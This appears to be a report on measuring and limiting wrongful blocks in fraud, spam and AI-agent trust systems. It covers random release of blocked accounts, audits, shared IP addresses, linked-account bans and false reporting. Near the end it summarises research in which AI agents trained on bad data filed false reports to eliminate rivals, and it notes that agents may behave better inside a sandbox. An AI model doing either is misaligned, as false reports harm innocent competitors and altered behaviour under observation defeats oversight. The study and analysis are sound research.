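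The same numbers give the false positive rate. There were 910,000 legitimate payments in all, and 890,000 of them were below 50. The detector would block the other 20,000, or 2.2 percent of legitimate payments. Even at that rate, one in five of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

The estimate has a margin of error. If a share p of n released cases is fraudulent, and the cases are independent, the 95 percent margin is about

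1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A smaller margin requires letting through more harm. The table assumes that each fraud costs $50.

| Share released | Payments released | Frauds let through | Cost | Estimated share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | $4,000 | 80% ± 7.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | $40,000 | 80% ± 2.5 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | $200,000 | 80% ± 1.1 |

Halving the margin of error costs four times as much, so the first or second row is probably enough unless the operator needs separate figures for many groups of customers.

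A small operator can also test for a feedback loop by releasing some of its blocked accounts. Under the earlier rule of three flags in 12 weeks, about 13 percent of blocked accounts are honest without a loop and about half with one. Suppose the operator has blocked 200 accounts. It releases one in ten, and 10 of the 20 released accounts turn out to be honest. The 95 percent range for the honest share is 27 to 73 percent, which is very wide but excludes 13 percent. If each of the 10 abusive accounts does $200 of damage during the trial, the trial costs $2,000. Removing the loop would then spare about 87 honest accounts every 12 weeks.

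This works only if the operator can find out which released accounts are honest. In payments, chargebacks settle most cases, though Manapat allowed about 60 days for them to arrive. For spam or misuse of an AI model, the operator may need complaints from victims or a careful investigation. It shouldn't use further flags from the same detector, because they would probably repeat its mistakes.

### Choosing the chance of release

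The chance of release can vary by case. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold, where the detector is least certain, and very few with extreme scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A risk team might budget $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, and it should spend most of that on the uncertain cases.

Very low chances of release make the estimate unstable. Suppose an operator blocks 1,000 borderline accounts and 1,000 with extreme scores. It releases 20 percent of the borderline accounts and finds 60 honest ones among those 200, which represent 300 honest accounts in the whole group. It releases 1 percent of the extreme accounts and finds one honest account among those 10, which represents 100. The operator therefore estimates that 400 of the 2,000 blocks, or 20 percent, were wrong. Without that one account in the sample, the estimate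 would have been 15 percent. Stripe's figures jumped in the same way whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left its 90-day window.

The operator should also release whole accounts or sessions instead of single attempts. Manapat's reason is that a thief may try the same card ten times, and ten linked attempts aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Releasing single attempts also rewards retrying, because an attacker with a 5 percent chance on each try has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries. Making one random draw per account, and keeping the result however often the user retries, prevents this. The operator should also keep the release secret, since abusive users who knew they were being tested might behave well until the test ended.

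The operator can reuse a weighted sample to estimate the effect of moving the blocking threshold from 50 to 62, compare any number of new detectors on the same cases, or train the next detector with the same weights. An ordinary live comparison would need a separate trial for each option.

### Conduct too dangerous to release

D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make evaluating a decision system both more important and harder. Stripe can put a price on a fraudulent payment and refund the victim, but nobody can do the same for a stalking victim or the targets of a biological attack, and these people never agreed to take part in a measurement. Tocker adds that regulations or product design often rule out releasing suspicious payments too.

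The operator should never release accounts blocked for such conduct, and should accept a less exact estimate of how many blocks are wrong. Suppose one block in ten is in this category, and the operator finds through random release that 20 percent of the other blocks are wrong. If every block in the category is right, 18 percent of all blocks are wrong. If every one is wrong, the figure is 28 percent. The operator should publish that range instead of assuming that the detector is always right about the worst offences. It should also define the category narrowly, because every extra case widens the range.

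An operator can sometimes restore a blocked account while still refusing the kind of request that led to the block. For example, if an AI company banned a user over a question about pathogens, it could restore ordinary service but have the model keep refusing questions on that subject. This would show whether banning the whole account was necessary, but not whether the original question was dangerous.

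Another complaint is that random release is unfair, because two accounts with the same record will be treated differently by luck. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that it would be unacceptable to decide every case at random, such as by releasing defendants on a coin flip. But their method needs only some chance of release for each kind of case, and the decision-maker can still accept everyone it believes to be safe. An operator that follows this rule uses chance only to lift blocks, so the only people worse off than under the detector's ordinary decisions are the potential victims of the accounts it releases. The risk to them is the real moral objection, and it is a good reason to keep the sample small.

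### Human review of a random sample

Where releasing blocked accounts is too risky, people can review a random sample of the blocks. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that platforms typically use such audits to report how often their moderation decisions are right. They warn that the result can be wrong if the reviewers make mistakes or if the sample comes from a different population than the decisions it should represent.

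An operator can correct for reviewers' mistakes if it knows how common they are. Suppose half of all blocked accounts are honest, and reviewers clear 70 percent of the honest ones and 10 percent of the abusive ones. They will report that 40 percent of blocked accounts are honest. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.4 and dividing by 0.7 − 0.1 gives the true figure of 50 percent. To measure the reviewers' error rates, the operator can give them some randomly released accounts whose outcomes it already knows, showing only the evidence available at the time of the block. Randomly releasing a small number of accounts can therefore make a much larger programme of human review more accurate.

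De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest relying on human judgement where experts consistently agree. That reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes the experts share. If they all misread a security consultant's work as an attack, their agreement will make that judgement look more certain.

Small samples can also mislead. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people checked 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of these and none of the harmless posts. All 6 labels were right, but with so few labels, the true accuracy could be as low as 54 percent. When the researchers looked specifically at labelled posts, they found wrong labels, including on film stills, album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. An operator should therefore sample from its blocks to measure wrongful ones, and from everything else to find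 the abuse it missed.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, would let a detector block automatically in a range of scores only if random audits show, with high confidence, that few of the cases there are legitimate. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent are legitimate, an operator needs at least 59 audited blocks with no mistakes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. For a limit of 1 percent, it needs 299. Deng's requirement is stricter than this because it covers many thresholds and dates at once.

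Deng simulated such audits on three sets of past transactions. With a 5 percent limit on wrongful blocks, the evidence justified automatic blocking in only one set, although automatic approval was often possible in all three. In the online shopping data, auditing 10 percent of cases left people the fewest cases to review, 23 percent of the total. Auditing 5 percent gave too little evidence to automate as much, and auditing 30 percent raised the workload to 38 percent because the audits took so much time. These figures are optimistic, since the simulated reviewers always gave the label recorded in the data.

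Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless the operator assumes some limit on how fast conduct changes. Because attackers change their methods, small, continuous audits and random releases are more useful than large ones every few years.

### Delays, sandboxes and restricted access

An operator can also hold a suspicious action for a while before letting it through. This helps if evidence arrives quickly, for example when a customer confirms a purchase by phone. It helps little when the evidence depends on the action taking place. A cardholder can't dispute a payment that is still on hold, so the operator may wait two months without learning whether it was fraudulent.

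A sandbox is a sealed copy of the system where actions have no outside effects. An operator could let a suspect AI agent finish its task there, with fake customer records and an email tool that sends nothing, and see whether it tries to steal the data. This can reveal an attack without harming anyone. But an agent that recognises the sandbox may behave better than usual, and an honest agent may behave oddly because the tools give strange answers. There are also no real recipients to complain. So a clean result in a sandbox is weaker evidence than a clean record after a real release.

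Restricted access is the easiest substitute to keep running. An account that loses the right to send bulk email but can still write to individuals keeps producing evidence, and it can earn back trust through good conduct, which a fully blocked account cannot do. The evidence is biased towards what the restriction allows, so months of polite individual messages don't show how the account would use bulk email. Some honest users will also have left in frustration. The operator can measure how behaviour differs under full access by restoring it to a few restricted accounts at random and comparing them with the rest.

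## Stopping penalties from spreading to linked accounts and agents

An account that was never flagged can lose trust because it shares an internet address, company, owner or tool with one that was. Operators have good reason to follow such links, since a banned spammer who opens a second account will probably send spam from that one too, but the same links also connect strangers.

| Link | Evidence when | Coincidence when |
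|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Only a few accounts use it | A phone company puts hundreds of customers behind it |
| Organisation or mail provider | The organisation directs the conduct or ignores complaints about it | The accounts only buy the same service |
| Owner or device | The same person controls both accounts now | A former employee or previous owner once had access |
| Tool that an AI agent depends on | The agent acted on the tool's faulty output | The agent could have called the tool but didn't |

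A link between accounts quickly becomes weaker evidence of abuse as more accounts share it. Suppose 1 percent of accounts are abusive and 30 percent of abusers keep a second account on the same internet address. If a known abuser shares an address with just one other account, that account has about a 31 percent chance of being abusive. If 99 others share the address, any of them could be the abuser's second account, if there is one, and each has only about a 1.3 percent chance of being abusive. With 999 others, the chance is 1.03 percent, barely higher than for an account picked at random.

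### Shared internet addresses

The older internet address system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses, so many phone and broadband companies put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, usually without the customers knowing.

*One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) measured how this affects visitors to websites protected by Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. By Cloudflare's estimates, the median share of requests that came from bots was almost the same for addresses shared in this way (4.8 percent) as for other addresses (4.7 percent), and the mean was lower (7 percent against 13.1 percent). Yet the websites' owners limited traffic from the shared addresses three times as often.

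The likely reason is that these limits count requests per address. If a site allows 100 requests a minute and an ordinary visitor makes 2, 60 visitors behind one address will exceed the limit. Cloudflare's own bot detection didn't show this bias, probably because it scores each request separately. We can't tell from the threefold difference how many of the limits were mistakes, since a real attacker can share a crowded address. But each limit affects everyone behind the address, and the burden falls mostly on poorer regions. North America and Europe received most of the large address blocks decades ago, while networks in Africa and South Asia have many more users per address.

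An operator can identify addresses that many people share. Giotsas and Fayed trained a program on about 200,000 addresses shared by phone and broadband customers, 180,000 used by VPNs and other relays, and 900,000 ordinary ones. The program relied largely on the diversity of traffic, because a thousand unrelated people use more kinds of software and visit more kinds of sites than one busy machine does. It classified 98 percent of test addresses correctly, though the labels came from indirect clues such as the names that network companies give their equipment.

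Addresses also pass from one customer to the next. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists, which list addresses that have sent spam or attacks. About 60 percent of the blocklists included at least one address that several people were using at once, and 53 percent included at least one from a range where addresses typically changed hands within a day. A single listing affected as many as 78 users for as long as 44 days. Both numbers are probably too low, because the researchers could count only people who were using the file-sharing network BitTorrent at the same moment, and their second measuring period lasted only 44 days.

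APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) reports the same team's survey of 65 network operators. It found that 59 percent used blocklists to block traffic directly, although 56 percent blamed address sharing for errors in the lists. More cautiously, 35 percent used the lists to send traffic to a more sophisticated check. Even a well-chosen half-life of four weeks would be far too long for addresses that change hands daily, because later customers would bear nearly all of the penalty.

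### Mail servers and whole networks

Companies such as SendGrid send email for many customers from the same servers. Singaraju and Kang (2007) warned in *RepuScore* that a spammer at one organisation could damage the reputation of every other organisation using the same IP address. A spammer could also escape a bad record by switching providers. Singaraju and Kang proposed attaching the score to the sender's domain name, which stays with the organisation when it changes providers.

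Customers often can't move off a shared IP address. Twilio, which owns SendGrid, tells customers on its trial and Essentials plans that it can't move them to another group of addresses when one in their group is blocklisted. Instead, it monitors the shared groups.

UCEPROTECT, a blocklist service, goes further and lists whole networks. According to Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-3.uceprotect.net*, UCEPROTECT's Level 3 list includes every address in a network once more than 100 of them, and at least 0.2 percent, have been flagged within seven days. In a network of 100,000 addresses, 200 flagged addresses are enough to list the other 99,800, which is 499 unflagged addresses for each flagged one.

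In *Non-Efficacious Use of UCEPROTECT RBL data in RIPEstat*, a complaint to a network operators' mailing list, Gok (2023) wrote that UCEPROTECT's Level 3 had listed Glide, a British carrier with over 350,000 customers, because of one abusive address. Gok had an interest in the matter because his company used Glide's network. One address shouldn't have been enough under the rule Intra2net describes, but Gok explained that a single address could collect many points, so the service may have been counting incidents instead of addresses. RIPE NCC, which had displayed UCEPROTECT's listings in a public lookup tool, replied that it had already replaced them in 2022.

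UCEPROTECT calls its Level 3 list a "boycottlist", in a passage that a customer quoted in *Why is Oracle Responsys listed level 3 at UceProtect*. It presents the list as a way to make innocent customers put pressure on a provider that tolerates abuse, not as evidence about each address. This could work if the customers can complain effectively or leave, but those who can do neither lose their email. UCEPROTECT itself warns of harm to innocent users. HetrixTools (2021), a monitoring service, quotes UCEPROTECT's advice to count a match as, for example, 2 points in a system where 5 points mark a message as spam. With that setting, a Level 3 match can contribute to a penalty but can't cause one alone.

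Another blocklist company, invaluement, put pressure on SendGrid without listing its shared servers. invaluement's *Service Provider DNSBLs* (2020) introduced a list of abusive SendGrid customers, identified by the customer numbers that SendGrid includes in the return addresses of its messages. A mail server can use the list to refuse one customer's mail and still accept everyone else's. The list was surprisingly short for the amount of criminal mail involved, and the abusive customers tended to keep the same numbers for days or weeks. invaluement later wrote that SendGrid had greatly improved or the spammers had gone elsewhere, probably both, and gave its list much of the credit, though that is the company's own judgement.

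### Accounts with the same owner

A ban on one account often extends to the owner's other accounts. When Google closes a developer's account on Google Play, its app store, for breaking the distribution agreement, it also closes any related accounts. The developer loses every app in the closed account, along with those apps' users and ratings, and may appeal once. Closing related accounts is easier to justify than penalising an address, because the ban is on a person and would achieve little if that person could carry on under another name.

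The difficulty is deciding which accounts the person controls. The press report *Google terminated a company's Play Store account* describes a company that lost its account after a former employee apparently broke the rules three years after leaving. Google also closed the owner's personal account and later reinstated both. The former employee's link to the company had once been real, but it was no longer evidence of who ran the company's apps.

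YouTube has a similar rule. After it closes a channel, the owner may not use, possess or create any other channel, and the rule also covers channels that repeatedly or prominently feature the owner. In a November 2025 statement, covered in PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*, YouTube explained that both software and people look for channels related to one it has closed.

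That month, the technology YouTuber Enderman reported losing a second channel because of a supposed link to a channel with three copyright strikes. According to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, the two had no apparent connection. Enderman's main channel was set to be banned next. If bans pass from channel to channel, one false link can close all of an owner's channels.

Neither company publishes how often it links accounts incorrectly. After complaints, YouTube reviewed hundreds of posts and the channels they concerned, and overturned only a handful of closures. But that review covered closures of all kinds, and judging by YouTube's examples, most did not involve linked accounts.

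Even a very accurate matching program can produce mostly false links, because it compares so many pairs. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 channels and compares each with a million others, and 500 of those billion pairs share an owner. If the program wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million, it will find about 1,000 false links, twice as many as the true ones. To keep false links near 10, it would need an error rate of one in 100 million. A platform should therefore have a person check a link before acting on it, and should require evidence that ties each channel directly to the banned owner. A channel closed because of a link shouldn't become the starting point for more closures.

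### Ericsson's proposal for AI agents' tools

Links between AI agents can spread real damage, because a tool that works as designed may still produce wrong results if another tool sends it faulty numbers. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of the network equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a shared trust record to address this problem in mobile phone networks. In its main example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update. The tool's maker notices and restricts it, but an agent from another company keeps following its advice because nobody passes on the news.

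Each tool's trust score is

100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅),

with a minimum of 0. Each p is a penalty between 0 and 100, and the weights w add up to 1. The five penalties measure:

- how far the tool's recommendations stray from settings the operator has approved
- whether it touched equipment outside its permitted area, which counts as either 0 or 100
- how much the network's performance changed after its actions
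- how often its recent recommendations were inconsistent
- how many anomalies it has had, with older ones counting for less

In the example, the recommendations stray by 60 percent of the allowed maximum. With a weight of 0.3, that subtracts 18 points. A drop in performance subtracts another 10 and an anomaly 3, which leaves the tool with 69.

One faulty action can trigger several of these penalties at once. When penalties arise within 60 seconds of the same logged action and concern the same piece of equipment, the system counts only the one with the largest weighted value. If it had traced all three penalties in the example to one action, the tool would have lost 18 points instead of 31. Internet routers had no such rule when they counted one broken link as four separate faults.

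The score moves a tool through a series of levels:

| Level | Score needed to enter it | Waiting period first | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Below 70 | None | Everything, under closer monitoring |
| Restricted | Below 50 | 24 hours as Monitored | Read only |
| Revoked | Below 20 | 4 hours as Restricted | Nothing |

A tool can't skip a level, however low its score. If the score recovers during a waiting period, the system cancels the next demotion. A tool needs an operator's approval to return from Restricted to Monitored. It needs a score of at least 80 and 14 days without an anomaly to return from Monitored to Trusted, the top level. New tools first spend at least a week in a learning level. Each further revocation doubles that period for a returning tool, up to eight weeks.

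A cascade then passes part of the penalty to other tools. Tools that directly depend on the faulty one lose half as many points as it did, tools that depend on those lose a quarter as many, and tools one step further lose an eighth. The cascade stops there. In the example, a tool that uses the antenna recommendations loses 9 points, falling from 95 to 86, and keeps its level.

The system also warns every company whose agents use the faulty tool and searches its log for the tool's recent actions. In the example, it finds 847 changes to 12 radio cells over 72 hours, so the operator can undo those and leave other recent changes alone.

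### Why halving doesn't keep a cascade small

Sharma and colleagues prove that a cascade always ends and that the penalty on each tool shrinks towards zero with distance. Both claims are true, but they don't limit the total damage, because the number of affected tools can grow faster than the penalty shrinks. Suppose each tool has five dependents, none of them shared, and the original penalty is 1:

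| Step | Tools affected | Penalty on each | Total for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.125 | 15.6 |

If each tool has five dependents and passes on half its penalty to each, the total grows 2.5 times at every step. Over three steps, a 20-point penalty on one tool would take about 488 points from 155 others. More generally, if each tool has b dependents and passes on a share γ of its penalty, the total at step d is (bγ)ᵈ times the original. This total shrinks only when bγ is below 1, so halving is enough only if tools have fewer than two dependents on average. bγ has the same role as loop gain in repeated penalties against a single account.

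The paper gives an upper limit for the total penalty, including the original, of 1.875 times the original. Its formula adds up the penalty at each step without multiplying by the number of tools at that step. If each tool has five dependents, the correct total is 25.4 times the original. Shared dependents would reduce this, since one cascade penalises each tool only once, but the main protection is the rule that stops the cascade after three steps. A fourth step would add another 39 times the original penalty.

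Dividing the penalty among the tools that relied on the faulty data would limit the total, but it would be a poor way to judge each tool. A tool is no safer because four others relied on the same data. Its penalty should depend on how much of the data it used and whether it checked that data.

A demotion caused by a cascade doesn't start a new cascade. Otherwise, every demoted tool could begin another three steps, and the three-step limit would achieve little. But a cascade can still cause another indirectly. If a tool is demoted to Restricted, it can no longer make changes. Tools that need those changes may then perform worse, and the system could record that as a new fault and start another cascade. To prevent this, the operator would have to check whether a recent restriction further up the chain explains a new fault.

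Penalties from separate cascades also add up. If five tools each lose 18 points because of one bad update, a tool that depends directly on all five loses 9 points five times. Its score falls from 100 to 55 and it becomes Monitored, although there was only one cause and the tool itself was not faulty. The rule about counting only the largest penalty doesn't cover this case, because it compares a tool's own penalties.

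### What the simulation found

Sharma and colleagues tested the proposal in a simulated network with 3 companies, 15 agents and 30 tools. Every two hours on average, a randomly chosen tool developed a fault and lost 10 to 30 points. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each run covering 72 simulated hours, and counted how many services a fault affected before it was contained.

| Arrangement | Average delay before users learn of a fault | Services affected |
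|---|---|---|
| No trust system | 3 hours | 7.71 |
| Each company keeps its own scores | 33 minutes | 3.82 |
| Companies also notify each other through separate connections | 0.5 seconds | 3.24 |
| Shared trust record | 0.055 seconds | 3.01 |

The researchers assumed the delays, so faster warnings unsurprisingly led to less damage. The shared record did only 7 percent better than separate connections between companies, though it would be easier to maintain with many companies.

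About 23 percent of faults produced overlapping penalties. Counting only the largest of several related penalties reduced the average penalty per fault from 18.7 points to 14.2, and the share of tools that wrongly ended up Revoked fell from 4.1 percent to 1.8. Elsewhere, the paper reports no unnecessary revocations, but there it counts only tools revoked with a score above the Restricted threshold. The system's rules make such revocations impossible, so the 1.8 percent figure is more informative.

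The case for the cascade is much weaker. The researchers varied the share of the penalty passed on at each step. The fourth column below is the product of their figures in the second and third.

| Share passed on | Tools demoted by cascade, per 100 faults | Share wrongly demoted | Wrong demotions per 100 faults | Services affected per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 36.9% | 6.6 | 3.03 |
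| 0.5 | 42 | 31.7% | 13.3 | 3.03 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 19.5% | 12.5 | 3.03 |

Sharma and colleagues recommend passing on 0.7 to 0.9 of a penalty for safety-critical services, partly because a smaller share of demotions is then wrong. But passing on 0.9 produces nearly twice as many wrong demotions as passing on 0.1, and the same number of services are affected. In this simulation, the warnings contained the faults, and the penalties on dependent tools added nothing measurable. The count of affected services may understate the cascade's effect, since it mostly reflects what happens before the warning arrives. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, a run with warnings but no cascade penalties.

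In 200 further runs, the researchers checked whether the cascade demoted the right tools. It demoted 91.7 percent of the affected tools, and 68.3 percent of its demotions were correct. However, the researchers had set a 0.3 probability of damaging each tool the cascade reached, and the second figure depends heavily on that choice. They consider wrong restrictions a minor problem because a tool regains full operation at its next clean evaluation. But their own rules for restoring a tool are much stricter, requiring an operator's approval and then two weeks without an anomaly.

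### When waiting is too slow

The waiting periods keep a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, from shutting down a useful tool. They also prevent a trusted tool from reaching Revoked in less than 28 hours, and for the first 24 it can still change the network. At the simulation's rate of two calls a minute, agents could call it 2,880 times in those 24 hours.

A tool with a perfect record could commit one severe breach and remain Trusted. The largest default weight is 0.3, so no single penalty can remove more than 30 points. If all the evidence comes from one action on one piece of equipment, only the largest penalty counts. The tool would then still have at least 70 points, and it becomes Monitored only below 70.

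The system can revoke a tool in the learning level immediately after a critical violation, but it has no such rule for a trusted tool, so an attacker who takes over a trusted tool gets more time than one who introduces a new tool. Operators can override the waiting periods by changing the thresholds, but the new thresholds apply to every tool under the same policy.

Other companies' agents can stop using a tool as soon as they receive a warning, as the agent in the antenna example does, but this protects only the agents that heed the warning. To stop the tool itself, the operator needs an emergency hold that doesn't depend on the score, because Pramod and colleagues found that hijacked agents typically completed the harm within two messages.

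### Choosing whom to penalise

An operator should penalise the smallest reliably identifiable party that controlled the conduct. For email, that is usually a customer or a domain, not a server. For an AI service that reaches users through another company, it is the individual user, although OpenAI may cut off the whole company if it sends no user identifiers. For a tool with a faulty update, it may be a single version of the tool.

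A penalty on a small identity, such as a single customer number, is easy to evade because a spammer can sign up for another. An operator can respond by giving new customers of a careless provider less access at first, which slows the spammer down without affecting the provider's established customers. A provider that keeps letting the same spammer back in is itself guilty of misconduct, which makes a penalty on the provider easier to defend.

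Where a link shows only that an account may have been affected, a warning is better than a penalty. It should name the faulty source and the period affected, so that the recipient can check its own work or switch to another source. If an agent keeps acting on data after a clear warning that the data are wrong, the operator can penalise it for that decision. Warnings needn't be overwhelming. In Ericsson's simulation, each fault produced an average of 1.3 notifications with two companies and 1.55 with ten.

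Finally, the operator should cap the total that an account can lose through all its links. On Ericsson's scale, a cap of 20 points would leave the tool with five faulty suppliers at 80 instead of 55. Links could still decide the outcome against a tool with faults of its own, as in UCEPROTECT's advice to give a bad network 2 points out of 5. The cap shouldn't apply to warnings or emergency holds, because several compromised suppliers can endanger even a well-behaved tool. The operator should also store the source of each link penalty, so that if a flag proves wrong, it can remove every penalty that came from it.

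## Handling false reports filed to harm a rival

Many operators let users or AI agents report one another, and they restrict accounts when the reports look convincing. A rival can exploit this by filing a false report to get an innocent account penalized.

### Coordinated reporting on social platforms

In *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu describe a district internet censorship office in eastern China where they did three months of fieldwork in 2022. The office had seven formal employees and could not order platforms to delete anything, so its staff used the same report button as ordinary users. Their reports often failed, so the office set up a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them on loan from other government offices, who all reported an unwanted post at about the same time. One weekly summary listed 301 targeted posts, of which the platforms removed 286, or 95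 percent.

The platforms defended themselves by giving less weight to reports from accounts that often filed them without a valid reason. The office got round this by using fresh accounts, and its staff welcomed the researchers partly because they wanted to borrow the researchers' accounts.

One officer believed that platforms deleted a post without review if enough people reported it at once, whatever reason they gave. But Zhang and colleagues write that either software or human reviewers could make the final decision, so the 95 percent figure doesn't show how many posts software removed on its own. The office was silencing complaints about local problems, but a business could use the same method against a competitor.

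In August 2020, Facebook suspended a network in Pakistan that had organised reports against critics of Islam and of the country's government, and against members of the Ahmadi religious minority. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty*, the network used a browser extension that filed reports automatically, and it taught people to create fake accounts for reporting. The network claimed credit for more than 200 removals, but the researchers couldn't confirm that its reports had caused them. Some of the targets had insulting fake names that did break Facebook's rules.

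Kayser-Bril (2021), in *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes teenagers in the Middle East who filed false reports for money. With free scripts and several accounts, one person could report an Instagram user hundreds of times in a few clicks. A 16-year-old from Iraq said that once Facebook had suspended the account, he emailed the company, claimed to be the owner and sent a photo of himself holding a handwritten code. Facebook then gave him the account, which he could sell for $20 to $50. The handover seemed automated, but this is the boy's own story, and Facebook declined to answer detailed questions on the record. A suspension shouldn't make an account easier to claim, so the operator should ask for proof of ownership that dates from before the suspension.

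Twitter's experience in 2021 shows that human review isn't enough either. The company had just begun letting people request the removal of photos of themselves posted without their consent. Human Rights First (2021) reported that leaders of an American neo-Nazi party had listed 48 accounts and told followers to flood Twitter with complaints about them. Twitter then wrongly suspended 12 journalists and extremism researchers, according to Engadget's *Twitter mistakenly suspended users after extremists abused its private image policy*. The company blamed a surge of malicious reports and admitted that its "enforcement teams made several errors", which suggests that people made at least some of the decisions. Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up In Suspending Accounts Under Its New Policy* argues that people will always abuse any tool for taking down content, so companies need to plan for abuse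 before they launch such a tool.

Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose 1 percent of accounts are abusive, and each reporter is four times as likely to report an abusive account as an honest one. Five independent reports raise the chance of abuse to 91 percent. If one person controls all five reporters, their reports are no stronger evidence than a single report, and the chance is only 4 percent. An operator should therefore group reports about the same conduct, use them to decide what to check, and base the penalty on what the check finds rather than on the number of reports.

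### AI agents that file false reports without being told to

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how AI agents use a reporting system when they compete with each other. They built three simulated environments:

- **Marketing:** 16 to 64 agents advertise products on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best.
- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
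- **Fishing:** 4 to 20 agents share a lake, where the fish stock grows back unless they catch too many.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. The agents received rules adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising standards, and an instruction to report anyone who broke them. Once the system removed an agent, it earned nothing more.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by giving models extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. The good agents in those runs had extra training on good advice and secure code. Ye and Steinhardt made the other bad agents with prompts. The mildest prompt told the agents to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could use the rules to eliminate competitors, and the third told them outright to file false reports.

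In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they would report another agent because it sold a competing product. When every report led to immediate removal, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The same pattern appeared with a second model, and false reports increased when the researchers raised the number of bad training examples from 10,000 to 20,000.

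In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt see this as a sign of strategy, because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else, while removing any competitor helps a marketer. Their explanation is plausible, but accurate reports were also easier to make there because every agent could see the others' catches. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed so many false reports here that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

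### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The first three have no memory of a reporter's record:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model, the verifier, read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason. It removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
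- **Backfire** works like Checked, but if the verifier rejects a report, it removes the reporter.

The other two, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reporter score, which measures how often its past accusations proved right. RepVote uses a version of the Beta score. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the reporter score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the verifier checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. The system then updates the score of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero.

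EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the one before:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

| Reporter's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 true, 3 false | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 20 true, 10 false | 0.67 | 0.12 |

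Suppose a new agent falsely reports a rival. The reporter's score of 2/3 is enough to trigger a check, and the verifier finds nothing. Under EscRepVote, the reporter's score then drops to 1/3, so its next report can't trigger a check alone. If another agent with the same record also reports the rival, the two scores add up to 2/3, and the verifier checks again.

The last two rows of the table show the weakness of RepVote. An agent that files two true reports for every false one can keep its score at 2/3 forever, and each false report still triggers a check. Under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 true reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two, and 36 to offset three. If an agent files 300 reports and keeps its score at or above 2/3, up to 100 of them can be false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

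Two loopholes remain. An attacker can open accounts that break the rules and then report them to build a record of true reports, so an operator should give little credit for catching brand-new accounts. A discredited agent can also keep repeating an accusation, because the published rule describes no way for the running total to decrease over time. An agent with two false reports on its record adds 1/6 to the total each time, so it can force another check by accusing the same rival in four successive rounds. Counting each reporter only once per accusation would prevent this.

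### How the five mechanisms performed

The researchers tracked the shares of bad and good agents that each mechanism removed over the rounds. They combined the two shares into a single score, where removing agents at random gets 1 and higher is better. They tested every combination of three environments and four kinds of bad agent, for 12 settings with eight runs each.

| Mechanism | Marketing, bad training data | Chatbots, bad training data | Fishing, bad training data | Chatbots, told to file false reports | Lowest of all 12 settings |
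|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

Backfire had both the best chatbot result and the worst result of any mechanism. When bad agents constantly file false reports, nearly every report exposes its sender. But Backfire also removes good agents, who sometimes report in error or have a correct report rejected by the verifier. Among chatbots with bad training data, it did worse than chance, at 0.72.

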